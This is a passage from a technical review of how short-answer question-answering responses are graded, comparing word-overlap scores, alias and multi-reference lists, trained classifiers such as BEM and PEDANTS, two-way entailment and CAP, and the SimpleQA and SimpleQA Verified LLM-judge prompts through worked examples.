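The first group includes elaborated answers. In 10.1% of all misses, or about 50 answers, the reference appeared word for word inside an explanation, as when the reference was "1995" and the response was "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". Containment would accept all of these. The figure probably understates the effect of length, because most of the systems wrote short answers and the researchers classified a long response only by the part that gave the answer. A paragraph that used a different form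 of someone's name would therefore count as a naming problem, even though its length alone was enough to fail exact match.

#### The 47 unsupported answers

The human judges rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers. Kamalloo and colleagues found that 47 of these were "unattributable", meaning they contained content that no source supports. The graders that had ranked the systems well often accepted these answers. The InstructGPT judge passed 30 of the 47, BEM passed 18 and the GPT-4 judge passed 9.

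Not all of these 47 are cases like C. The paper's main example is a detailed answer saying that Jack Nicholson won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, but he won it in 1976. The direct answer is wrong, and the details only make it look convincing. The paper does not separately count correct direct answers that came with false side claims.

The mistakes reversed a ranking. BEM and the InstructGPT judge scored the zero-shot version above the few-shot version, by 4 and 9 points respectively, but human judges preferred the few-shot version. Exact match put the two in the right order, but for the wrong reason, since it penalised the zero-shot version for its format.

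### Widening the reference

Another response to these problems is to keep the simple comparison and store more to compare with.

#### Other names for the same answer

Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, begin with a question about who runs Apple. The reference was "Timothy Donald Cook", so "Tim Cook" counted as wrong. They looked up each reference in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added every alias listed there. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they used the aliases its creators had already collected from Wikipedia.

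| Benchmark | References per question, before | After | Exact match, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.00 | 14.03 | 49.9% | 54.7% |
| Natural Questions | 1.74 | 13.04 | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| SQuAD | 1.00 | 5.60 | 18.9% | 19.6% |

The gains are modest for so many extra references. TriviaQA gained most because 93% of its answers are named entities, such as people and places. On SQuAD, only 32% of the references had aliases in the database. A database of entities contains few aliases for answers that are numbers, reasons or ordinary phrases.

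To check that the new credit was deserved, Si and colleagues read 50 answers per benchmark that had changed from incorrect to correct. They agreed with 50, 48 and 47 of the changes on the three benchmarks. Errors were more common when they used the aliases to find training examples, and in 16 of 50 examples from SQuAD the added answer was wrong. One question asked for Everton football club's semi-official nickname, "the people's club", and the alias list added "Everton F. C." An alias like that is particularly harmful with containment, because a response could pass by repeating the club's name from the question.

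#### Several human answers

A benchmark can also ask several people the same question and store all their answers. Bulian and colleagues measured the effect on SQuAD, where questions have up to six references and about three on average. They scored three systems with token F1, first against one reference and then against all of them:

| System | One reference | All references | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
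| BiDAF | 73.31 | 80.79 | 83.25 |
| XLNet | 86.63 | 94.15 | 96.67 |
| Luke | 87.30 | 94.99 | 96.76 |

The extra references raised each system's score by about 7.5 points and closed most of the gap with the human verdicts. So a score based on one reference is not comparable with a score based on several, even if both are called F1. Further references are expensive, and each new one is less likely to contain a phrase the others lack.

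A benchmark can store a pattern that matches many acceptable answers, for example by making a first name optional, instead of listing every acceptable string. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this on 444 old TREC questions. Pattern matching gave almost the same ranking of seven systems as human judges did, apart from the two versions of InstructGPT, but it underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average.

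#### Several levels of detail

Alias lists treat all accepted answers as equally good. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, instead store answers in order from fine to coarse. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the references are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". They call this setting GRANOLA, and grading takes two steps:

1. Find the finest level i at which the token F1 between the response and a reference exceeds a chosen threshold.
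2. Set accuracy to 1 if there is such a level, and informativeness to exp(−λ(i − 1)). If there is no match, both are 0.

The constant λ determines how quickly informativeness falls as answers become coarser. If λ is 0.5, "Westcliff-on-Sea" has an informativeness of 1, "Essex" 0.61 and "England" 0.37, while all three count as accurate.

The researchers built a dataset of 12,452 questions by giving a language model short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database, and asking it for coarser answers. In the 124 questions they checked by hand, every generated answer was correct, though some were too trivial to be useful, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer.

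With ordinary responses from Google's PaLM 2 models, the extra levels raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models usually gave a specific answer even when it was wrong. The gain was nearly 20 points when the researchers sampled several responses and had a model state what they had in common. If three samples give different dates in 1958 for someone's birth, this method returns "1958". Yona and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from guessing, since a person's country of birth is much easier to guess from their name than the city.

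The coarse references also create a new way for a response with a false detail to pass. Suppose the true date is December 1, 1958, and the response is "August 15, 1958". The response shares one of three words with the full date, so it scores 0.33. Against the coarse reference "1958", it scores 2 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. A threshold below 0.5 would therefore accept the response as correct at a coarser level, even though its day and month are wrong.

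#### What more references can't fix

These repairs add other ways of giving the direct answer, but they don't help a grader with the content around it. No alias for Weghorst mentions the penalty shoot-out, so B still fails exact match and loses two thirds of its F1. Someone could add B in full as an extra reference, but the next model would add a different fact.

A reference list doesn't help with C either, because even a long list of correct answers can't show that a side claim is false. A longer list could even benefit D, since each new name is another string that a containment check might find.

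### Word matching in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use all three scores, often on responses they have forced to be short. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) tells the models to give only the answer to each of 500 TriviaQA questions, then marks a response correct if it contains any alias of the reference answer.

Word matching is also a common reward in training, where a grader may have to score millions of responses. In *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is the extracted answer's token F1 if that F1 is at least 0.3 and zero otherwise, while the reported results use exact match. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) uses the same threshold. By the length formula, a response that contains the whole reference scores above 0.3 only if it has fewer than about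 5.7 times as many words as the reference. If the model submitted them as its final answer, B and C would each get a reward of 0.33, and D would get 0.5.

Exact match avoids rewarding D but gives a model less to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to search Wikipedia, and compared exact match with two rewards based on token F1. Exact match gave the worst results in all three repetitions, even when it was also the final test, possibly because the training method learns from differences in score between five attempts at the same question, and under exact match all five often score zero. The result may not hold for larger models. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of models with at least 3 billion parameters in which plain token F1 did worse than exact match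 because the model stopped giving final answers.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses exact match only as a first filter. It accepts a search answer that exactly matches a reference and sends any other answer to an LLM judge. An exact match can't contain extra content, so the filter rarely accepts a wrong answer. Every longer response, including B, C and D, goes to the judge.

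## Matching meaning: trained classifiers and two-way entailment

Word matching fails on paraphrases, and running a large language model on every response is slow and expensive. Several graders instead use a small neural network or a simple statistical classifier to compare the meaning of a response with that of the reference. Most don't consult any other source. Li and colleagues timed some of these graders and GPT-4 on 10,000 responses. Their own classifier took about a minute on an ordinary processor, a neural matcher took about five minutes on a graphics card, and GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120.

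How these graders treat extra content depends on what they test for. Some measure how similar two texts are, some predict a human rater's verdict, and some check whether one text follows from the other.

### Similarity and agreement

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a program can compare two texts by calculating how close their lists are. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated.

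BERTScore applies this idea to individual words. As Aguirre, Caso and colleagues (2025) describe in *A-VERT*, it computes an embedding for each word in its context, then pairs every word with the most similar word in the other text. The average similarity over the response's words is the precision, and the average over the reference's words is the recall. BERTScore combines the two as token F1 does, but uses word similarity in place of exact matches.

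That change helps with paraphrases, but it also gives credit to wrong answers of the same type as the reference. Suppose identical words have a similarity of 1, any two different footballers' names 0.8, and a name and an ordinary word 0.4. For the reference "Wout Weghorst", the response "Wout Weghorst scored twice" has a recall of 1 and a precision of (1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.7, so it scores 0.82. The wrong answer "Virgil van Dijk" has a precision and recall of 0.8, so it scores 0.80. Token F1 would give these responses 0.67 and 0.

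Networks such as BERT learn by predicting missing words from the surrounding text, and two footballers' names, or two words with opposite meanings, can fit many of the same gaps. Li and colleagues found that neural matchers often accepted pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "left" and "right" as matches, especially when both answers were short. Two texts on the same topic can disagree, and the closer their topics are, the less a similarity score reflects the disagreement.

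BERTScore grades short answers poorly. On the SQuAD pairs that Bulian and colleagues collected, it agreed with human raters 70.3% of the time, or 70.9% with a tuned threshold. Token F1 did better with and without tuning. A grader that rejected every pair would have agreed with the raters 54.7% of the time.

#### Comparing with wrong answers too

Aguirre and colleagues try to get around the problem by storing wrong answers as well as right ones. Their method has four steps:

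1. Build one group of correct answers to the question and one group of wrong answers.
2. Add versions of each answer in typical chatbot wording, such as "Therefore, the answer is: ..."
3. Measure how close the response is to every text in each group, and keep the highest figure for each group.
4. Put the response in the group with the higher figure.

This removes the need for a threshold. An answer of "Virgil van Dijk" may be close to "Wout Weghorst", but it is even closer to the "Virgil van Dijk" in the wrong group.

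Human annotators labelled 16,380 responses from three language models to test the method. The best balanced accuracy (1 minus the balanced error) with plain embedding distance was 0.847. The published figures imply a strict error of about 0.18 and a lenient error of about 0.13. The headline accuracy of 96% comes from a reranker, a model that reads both texts together and scores their relevance. Its strict error was about 0.01 and its lenient error about 0.08.

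The method works only where wrong answers are available. Multiple-choice tests include them, and for a test without options, Aguirre and colleagues took them from the program that generates its questions. A benchmark of open questions has no list of wrong answers, so someone would have to guess which mistakes models will make.

We can also learn little about side claims from the 96%, because the annotators judged only whether a response matched the stored answer. B and C both name Weghorst, so both should fall in the correct group. D contains a name from each group, but the method has to put it in one of them.

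### BEM: learning from human verdicts

Bulian and colleagues trained a classifier, BERT matching (BEM), to predict whether a rater would accept a response in place of the reference. They started from BERT-Base, a network with 110 million parameters, and trained it for less than five minutes on 9,090 rated pairs from SQuAD. BEM returns a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 normally counts as acceptance.

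The researchers tested the classifier with three sets of inputs. With only the response and the reference, it agreed with raters on 89.3% of one system's answers. Adding the question raised this to 90.7%, because whether a missing or added word matters often depends on the question. Adding the Wikipedia passage as well lowered it to 89.5%. The researchers estimate that only 2–3% of examples need a close look at the passage, and its length probably made it a distraction, so they left it out of the final version.

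On the test set, BEM matched raters' judgments 89.7% of the time, against 82.9% for token F1 with a tuned threshold. BEM also depends less on having several references. With only one, the three systems' BEM scores fell by about 4 points and their token F1 scores by about 7.5. Outside SQuAD, the researchers reviewed 300 answers to NQ-Open questions and agreed with BEM on 87%.

The direction of the comparison matters. When Bulian and colleagues made BEM symmetric, so that response and reference became interchangeable, its test accuracy fell to 84.6%. They don't explain how they did this, but a drop is expected because answer equivalence lets a fuller answer replace a short one but not the reverse, and a symmetric grader has to treat both cases alike.

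#### Why BEM tends to accept added detail

BEM's preference for fuller answers also makes it prone to accepting invented details. Bulian and colleagues warn that a generative model may add a middle name or a more precise date that its sources don't support. In a small experiment, BEM generally accepted such answers.

They attribute this to the training data. Every answer in it came from a system that copied phrases out of a passage, so added details were usually true, and raters accepted 70% of the pairs. BEM therefore had few chances to learn that a more specific answer can be wrong. If the reference is "1958", it can score "August 15, 1958" as an improvement even if the day or month is wrong.

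The problem is made worse because BEM has to predict the raters' verdict without the passage, which they could check additions against. It can learn which kinds of addition raters usually accept, but B and C contain the same kind. This is consistent with the comparison of twelve systems, where BEM passed 18 of the 47 answers with unsupported content.

Other researchers have since used BEM on answers from generative models. In *Encyclopedic VQA*, Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues (2023) use it to grade answers to questions about landmarks and species in photographs, such as who founded a particular monastery. For questions with several correct answers, they first compare the list in the response with the list in the reference. The response passes if the items common to both lists make up at least half of all the distinct items. If the reference names two countries, a response that names both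 plus two wrong ones scores 2/4 = 0.5 and passes.

### PEDANTS: different thresholds for different rules

Li and colleagues built a classifier, also called PEDANTS, around their seven rules for judging answers. They argue that answers with the same word overlap can differ from the reference in different ways. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have a token F1 of 0.5, so a single threshold has to accept both or reject both, even though the first is an alias and the second leaves out most of the date.

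PEDANTS works in three steps:

1. One classifier estimates the question type: who, why, how, what, when, where or which.
2. Another estimates which of the seven rules applies to this question, reference and response.
3. A final classifier combines those estimates with token F1, precision, recall and the words themselves, and returns "correct" or "incorrect".

All three are logistic regressions, which multiply each input by a learned weight, add up the results and accept an answer if the total is high enough. The training data is the 9,090 pairs from Bulian and colleagues plus 3,989 examples that GPT-4 wrote from hand-made samples. GPT-4 also assigned the rule and question type to every example.

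When a response contains extra detail but the core is right, Li and colleagues want a lower overlap threshold together with high recall. For "France, Europe" with the reference "France", recall is 1 but token F1 is only 0.67. Nobody sets the lower threshold by hand. It follows from the weights, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the classifier accepts a response if

4 × F1 + 1 × (probability that the extra-detail rule applies) − 2 > 0

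F1 has to exceed 0.5 if that probability is 0, but only 0.25 if it is 1. Response B has an F1 of 0.33, so it fails in the first case and passes in the second.

The verdict on a long response therefore depends heavily on step 2. B and C have identical overlap scores and differ only in a country's name, which doesn't show who won. If the rule classifier treats both as extra detail, both pass. D has an F1 of 0.50, so it also passes unless the rule classifier classifies it as irrelevant or inaccurate information. The design is also limited because the final classifier only adds up its inputs, so a rule can raise or lower the overall threshold for passing but can't change how much recall counts.

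The results match this description fairly well. When Li and colleagues grouped test responses by the rule the classifier had assigned, agreement with human judges was highest for aliases, at about 90%, and lowest for numbers and dates, at about 75%. PEDANTS was reliable on responses with more or less detail than the reference, but weak on those with irrelevant information. It also has a small vocabulary, so if "chilly" isn't in it, PEDANTS can't match the word to its synonym "cold" and falls back on counting shared words.

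### Entailment in two directions

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Weghorst scored twice" entails "Weghorst scored", but the reverse doesn't hold. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two statements, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates three probabilities: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts the hypothesis, and that it does neither (neutral).

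Entailment has a direction, which similarity lacks. Testing it both ways sorts responses into four groups:

| Does the response entail the reference? | Does the reference entail the response? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Same meaning |
| Yes | No | The response adds something |
| No | Yes | The response leaves something out |
| No | No | A different answer, right or wrong |

A name like "Wout Weghorst" can't entail anything, so a grader first has to combine each answer with the question. The reference becomes "Wout Weghorst scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup". A has the same meaning. B and C both entail the reference, but it entails neither of them because it doesn't mention the shoot-out. The test detects that both add something but doesn't distinguish the true addition from the false one.

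D may end up there too, because "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst scored open-play goals" entails that Weghorst scored one. If the reference statement were "The only Dutch player who scored in open play was Wout Weghorst", D would contradict it. The grade can therefore depend on how a program phrases an intermediate sentence.

#### From source passages to references

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, used entailment to check answers without a reference answer. The premise was the source-passage sentence containing the answer, rewritten to make sense on its own, and the hypothesis was the question and answer combined into a statement. On a set that mixes questions the passage can answer with ones it can't, their NLI model accepted 82.5% of correct answers to the answerable questions and rejected 78.5% of proposed answers to the unanswerable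 ones.

It also rejected some correct answers by design. "Ted Danson" is the right answer to a question about who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*, but it was rejected because the sentence said only that he plays a character called Michael. A passage could also help a grader check side claims, but most benchmarks with short references don't supply one.

In *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, Yao and Barbosa (2024) tested whether the response entails the reference and whether the reference entails the response. They used GPT-3.5 to write the statements they compared and to judge entailment. They called a response "superior" if it entails the reference but not the reverse, and "inferior" if the reference entails it but not the reverse, and they accepted both. For example, for a question about where the body best absorbs iron, with the reference "in the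 duodenum", they labelled "the small intestine" inferior but acceptable. The human annotator had also accepted it.

This method agreed with human verdicts 88% to 93% of the time on five systems' answers to Natural Questions. BERTScore agreed 68% to 76% of the time, and a second person agreed about 96% of the time.

An answer labelled "superior" is not necessarily better, because the procedure doesn't check whether the added content is true. On Natural Questions, people were somewhat more likely to accept superior answers than equivalent ones. On TriviaQA, the odds that people had accepted a superior answer were about a sixth of the odds for an equivalent one. The TriviaQA figure is based on 168 superior answers, but it is a reason not to give bonus marks for saying more than the reference.

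Superior answers were also rare, making up 3% of the answers to Natural Questions, even though four of the five systems were chat or instruction-following models that write freely. This may be because turning a long response into a single statement removes many of its side claims. If so, B and C would both be reduced to A before the entailment test.

### CAP: combining the two directions in one score

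Context-Aware Precision (CAP), from Yotkova and colleagues, turns two-way entailment into a number between 0 and 1 and is designed to follow their ordering of eight answer classes. CAP first rewrites each question-answer pair as a statement, using a small language model that they trained on 8,800 examples. An NLI model then estimates the probabilities of entailment, neutrality and contradiction twice, once with the reference as premise and once with the response as premise.

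For each direction, CAP computes

D(premise → hypothesis) = P(entailment) + λ × P(neutral)

and then combines the two:

CAP = α × D(reference → response) + (1 − α) × D(response → reference)

The constant λ sets how much credit a neutral relation gets, and a contradiction gets none. α sets the balance between the two directions. D(reference → response) is low when the response contains anything that the reference doesn't support, and D(response → reference) is low when the response leaves something out. Yotkova and colleagues chose α = 0.85 and λ = 0.30 after trying several combinations on 1,000 held-out examples. At α = 0.85, an addition lowers the score far more than an omission does.

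#### An elaboration and a half answer

Suppose a question asks which two players scored for Argentina against the Netherlands before the shoot-out, and the reference is "Nahuel Molina and Lionel Messi". One response is "Nahuel Molina and Lionel Messi, whose goal was a penalty", which is complete and accurate. Another is "Lionel Messi", which is half an answer. The probabilities below are assumptions, in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction:

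| Response | Reference → response | D | Response → reference | D | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate elaboration | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.320 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.976 | 0.42 |
| Partial answer | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.976 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.320 | 0.88 |

For the elaboration, CAP = 0.85 × 0.320 + 0.15 × 0.976 = 0.42. For the partial answer, CAP = 0.85 × 0.976 + 0.15 × 0.320 = 0.88. The two responses have the same pair of directional scores in reverse order, and α sets the weight of each direction. The partial answer therefore scores more than twice as high as the elaboration, even though the elaboration is the full answer.

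Yotkova and colleagues observed this in practice. They measured how often a metric gives the better of two responses the higher score, where random guessing would achieve 50%. CAP scored a correct answer with accurate additions above a partial answer only 16.3% of the time. Its average score was 0.84 for partial answers and 0.50 for correct answers with accurate additions. The researchers attribute the failure to CAP's formula and call this comparison the clearest sign of the trade-off in its design.

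#### How CAP compares with other metrics

The table shows the same measure, in per cent, for all pairs of differently ranked responses and for three difficult comparisons. BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR are word-overlap scores, and COMET is a neural metric for judging translations.

| Metric | All pairs | Accurate over false additions | Accurate additions over partial | Different correct answer over wrong one |
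|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 51.6 | 34.8 | 51.4 | 36.8 |
| ROUGE-L | 55.4 | 27.7 | 27.4 | 35.7 |
| METEOR | 53.7 | 36.4 | 70.7 | 39.9 |
| BERTScore | 56.2 | 30.9 | 32.0 | 57.2 |
| COMET | 61.1 | 41.6 | 26.9 | 61.0 |
| CAP | 77.7 | 69.5 | 16.3 | 73.2 |

CAP has the best overall result by a wide margin and is the only metric that beats chance at ranking accurate additions above false ones. METEOR is the best at ranking accurate additions above partial answers, probably because it weights recall more than precision and so penalises extra words less, but its overall result is close to chance.

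Yotkova and colleagues didn't test token F1, BEM, PEDANTS or an LLM judge, the most obvious alternatives to CAP, on these examples. CAP's 77.7% isn't comparable with BEM's 89.7%, because CAP's figure is for ranking two responses and BEM's is for accepting or rejecting one.

The 69.5% needs explaining, because the reference usually doesn't cover an addition, whether true or false. According to Yotkova and colleagues, false additions lead the NLI model to assign more probability to contradiction. If "whose goal was a header" changed the probabilities from 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 to 0.05, 0.50, 0.45, D(reference → response) would drop from 0.32 to 0.20 and CAP from 0.42 to 0.32. But an NLI model should predict a contradiction only if the addition conflicts with the reference, the question or something the model learned in training. Such a conflict is more likely with the textbook facts in this dataset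 than with the result of a particular shoot-out, so the figure is probably lower for obscure questions.

#### CAP on real responses

Those results come from answers that a language model wrote to fit each class. Yotkova and colleagues also applied CAP to real responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B, which people had sorted into the eight classes. The preference for partial answers mostly disappeared on these responses. GPT-4o's accurate elaborations averaged 0.40 and its partial answers 0.36. Only Gemini's partial answers averaged higher than its elaborations, 0.49 against 0.44. A likely reason is that the artificial partial answers were exact subsets of the reference, so the reference entailed them, whereas real ones often use other words or add content.

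Elaborations still scored low. GPT-4o's false additions averaged 0.37, only slightly below its accurate ones, though there were just six false ones. Correct answers that differed from the reference scored even lower, at 0.32, because neither the answer nor the reference entails the other.

CAP is meant for ranking answers, but its scores run from 0 to 1, so people may use them as marks. If every correct answer deserves 1, including those with accurate additions, the average scores for GPT-4o imply a strict error of 0.42. Its correct answers would therefore get little more than half marks on average, mainly because so many of them elaborated or gave a different valid answer. The lenient error is 0.28, counting partial answers and answers with false additions as incorrect.

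The rewriting step can introduce errors. People checked 1,353 generated statements and found 90% correct. When the question had introductory sentences, however, a third of the statements were unusable and another tenth changed the meaning. CAP may then compare claims that neither the response nor the reference made.

### What a different balance would cost

Lowering α looks like an easy fix. Take the ideal case, in which the NLI model is certain and the only relations are entailment and neutral. Then

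- accurate elaboration: CAP = αλ + (1 − α)
- partial answer: CAP = α + (1 − α)λ

The partial answer's lead is the difference between these scores, (2α − 1)(1 − λ), which is positive whenever α is above 0.5 and λ is below 1. The table compares these ideal scores, with λ = 0.30, with CAP's measured accuracy over all pairs in the held-out examples.

| α | Ideal score, elaboration | Ideal score, partial answer | Measured accuracy, all pairs |
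|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 77.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 76.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 76.2% |

Lowering α from 0.85 to 0.50 would reduce overall accuracy by less than one point and remove the built-in advantage of partial answers. To rank elaborations above partial answers, α must be below 0.5. Yotkova and colleagues tried only one such setting, α = 0.30 with λ = 0, which had an accuracy of 74.2%.

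Lowering α also makes it harder to separate accurate additions from false ones, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Both kinds of addition leave the correct answer intact, so both responses entail the reference and D(response → reference) is about the same for them. Any difference in score has to come from D(reference → response), which α multiplies. In the example of the penalty and the header, the gap between the two CAP scores is 0.85 × 0.12 = 0.10 at α = 0.85. It shrinks to 0.06 at α = 0.50 and to less than 0.04 at α = 0.30, so random variation in the other term is more likely to reverse the order. The published results for other values of α cover only all pairs together, so it is unknown how far the 69.5% would fall.

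A low α also lets a response score well by listing several possible answers. If the statements don't specify that there was only one scorer, a response that joins five players' names with "and" entails the reference as long as one of them is Weghorst. Its ideal score is the same as an accurate elaboration's, which is 0.41 at α = 0.85 and 0.79 at α = 0.30. A high α keeps such lists from scoring well, but it also penalises accurate elaborations.

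Raising λ would also narrow the gap between partial answers and elaborations. But it would give more credit to every response that the reference neither supports nor contradicts, including irrelevant and wrong ones.

### Scoring smaller claims

Yotkova and colleagues suggest a different fix, splitting answers into smaller parts and testing each for entailment. Yao and Barbosa also suggest matching smaller units of meaning to handle more complex answers, but neither paper tests the idea.

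B contains three claims: Weghorst scored in open play, he scored twice, and Argentina won on penalties. If B is tested as one statement, all of it is marked unsupported because two of the claims are. Testing each claim separately shows that the first is fully supported and the other two are neutral. A grader could then report coverage, which is the share of the reference's claims that the response entails, and support, which is the share of the response's claims that the reference entails.

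| Response | Coverage | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A: the name alone | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| B: true additions | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| C: one false addition | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| D: two names | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| "Lionel Messi" for the two Argentine scorers | 1/2 | 1/1 |

Unlike CAP, coverage alone would rank B above the half answer, but it would also give full marks to C and D. Support can't correct this, because B's support is lower than D's and equal to C's.

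Splitting isolates the claim that makes C false, "the Netherlands won on penalties", so a grader could check it. But that claim is still neutral when compared with the reference alone. The false claim in D, "Virgil van Dijk scored in open play", is also neutral unless the reference includes a statement that Weghorst was the only Dutch player to do so.

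## Instructions given to language-model judges

An LLM judge can follow written instructions, unlike the graders in the last two sections. Its training also covers many facts, so it may detect that Argentina, not the Netherlands, won the shoot-out. The prompt determines whether it should mark response C down for that error, so the same judge can accept C under one prompt and reject it under another.

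### The SimpleQA grader

Wei and colleagues grade SimpleQA with a version of ChatGPT that sees the question, the reference and the response. It returns one of three grades:

- Correct: the response "fully contains the reference answer without contradicting the reference answer".
- Incorrect: the response contradicts the reference in any way, even tentatively.
- Not attempted: the response doesn't fully give the reference answer, but doesn't contradict it either.

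The third grade, "not attempted", separates responses like "I don't know" from made-up answers. It also covers advice to look the answer up online.

The prompt explains the grades mainly through examples. In one, the question is about the names of Barack Obama's children, and the reference is "Malia and Sasha". A response that adds both daughters' dates of birth is graded correct, so over-explanation is not penalised. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is graded incorrect. "Malia" alone is also graded incorrect, but "Malia" with an admission of not knowing the other name is graded "not attempted".

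Another response gives no names and states that Obama has three children, which is incorrect because the reference lists two names, implying two children. A judge can therefore use a short reference to catch a false side claim if the reference implies something about the same subject. The reference "Wout Weghorst" can't be used this way to check a claim about who won the match.

#### Hedged answers

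Under the SimpleQA prompt, a hedge (a phrase such as "I think" that signals doubt) does not change whether an answer is graded correct or incorrect. "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is graded correct. A response that offers three possible pairs of names, one of them right, is graded incorrect. One of the paper's sample responses to the football question names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk probably scored too, and it is also graded incorrect.

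The rule permits hedging and guessing if the response includes the whole reference and contains "no incorrect information or contradictions". This condition makes the grade for C uncertain. Under the definitions of the three grades, C is correct because it names Weghorst, and its false claim that the Dutch won on penalties doesn't contradict that. The ban on incorrect information would fail C, but it appears in a rule about hedging, and C doesn't hedge. Read literally, the instructions pass C but fail the same sentence with "I think" in front of it. That distinction seems to serve no purpose, and a judge may well apply the ban to every response, in which case C fails too.

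#### How well the grader works

Wei and colleagues checked the grader informally by reading 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. That is a low error rate, but they don't report how many of the 300 contained side claims, so the check is weak evidence about cases like C.

The paper also gives a second, less favourable figure. To test the quality of the references, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader rejected 56 of the answers. The researchers read all 56 and found that 15, more than a quarter, were correct. The grader still wrongly rejected only about 1.6% of correct answers (15 of 959), assuming that the 944 it accepted were all right. These answers came from a person and were probably short.

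### Finding where the grader wavers

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, describe a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions that they built at Google. They noticed that models often write more than these questions need, and they wanted a grader that could cope. To find the weak points of the original prompt, they took three steps:

1. They collected responses from several models.
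2. They had the judge grade each response ten times at a temperature of 2.0.
3. They read the responses on which the ten grades disagreed most.

Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Near 0, a judge almost always returns the most probable grade. At 2.0, less probable grades come up more often, so the ten grades tend to split when the grades' probabilities are close.

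Four kinds of response caused repeated disagreement:

- a correct answer with added information, or with a correction to the question
- a number that is close to the reference
- a claim that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find
- a soft refusal, in which the model hedges or disputes the question without giving an answer

In the example of the first kind, the question is who governed the Indian state of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949. The reference answer is "Sri Prakasa". The response names him but adds that he served until May 1950, a year later than the question suggests. The name is right either way, but the reference doesn't show whether the added date is a useful correction or a false side claim.

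This method detects only unstable grades, so if a judge gives a response the same wrong grade ten times, no human reads it. Haas and colleagues also don't report how often each pattern occurred, so their list shows where the prompt was unclear but not how much this affected scores.

### The revised rules

The new prompt is 161 words longer than the original. It keeps the three grades and changes how the judge should treat added information, rival answers and numbers.

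#### Only the direct answer counts

Haas and colleagues now tell the judge that "only the direct answer matters" and that it should ignore extra information and corrections to the question, provided they don't contradict the reference. They also deleted the ban on incorrect information. With these changes, C is clearly correct.

This suits the reader who wanted the grade to show whether the model knew who scored, and it fits the benchmark, which measures how many facts a model can recall without searching. But a model can now surround a correct name with any number of false statements without losing credit, unless one contradicts the reference. So a high score on SimpleQA Verified is not evidence that the rest of a model's text is reliable.

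#### Rival answers need a choice

A response may mention several candidates if it "eventually commits to a single candidate answer", which the judge then grades. If the response never commits, the judge grades it as *not attempted*. Haas and colleagues moved the example with three possible pairs of names from *incorrect* to *not attempted*.

Under this rule, "van Dijk or Weghorst, most likely Weghorst" is correct and "van Dijk or Weghorst" is not attempted. D is harder to grade because it joins the names with "and". If D means that both men scored, it resembles "Malia, Sasha, and Susan", which is still incorrect. But if the judge reads the names as alternatives because the question asks for one player, D is not attempted.

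The choice between these two grades affects the main SimpleQA score, the F-score. This is the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of attempted questions. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted, it works out as

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

An incorrect response adds 2 to the denominator of the F-score, while one that is not attempted adds 1. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 40 wrong, and doesn't attempt 10. Its F-score is 100 / (100 + 80 + 10) = 52.6%. If 10 of the 40 wrong responses listed answers without choosing one, the new rule counts them as not attempted, and the same set of responses scores 100 / (100 + 60 + 20) = 55.6%.

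Haas and colleagues want to make sure that a model gains nothing by listing guesses. A list without a choice now scores the same as "I don't know", whereas Wei and colleagues show that a single guess raises the expected F-score whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The original rule scored such a list worse than "I don't know". Removing that penalty seems fair to a model that narrows the answer down to two names, since a user can do more with two names than with none, but it is generous to a model that lists ten.

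#### Numbers with a stated range

The original prompt requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. If the reference is "120k", 115k and 124k pass because both round to 120k, but 113k fails. The rule suits rounded references but is harsh when the reference is exact. For example, the reference for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578, and the judge marked a response incorrect that was 46 visitors short.

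Haas and colleagues instead write an acceptable range into each numeric reference. The width depends on the kind of quantity:

| Kind of quantity | Margin | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and numbers that are exact by nature | None | 89 |
| Medium-sized quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 |
| Large quantities, generally above 10,000 | About 5% | 12 |
| Codes, identifiers and faulty entries | Excluded | 16 |

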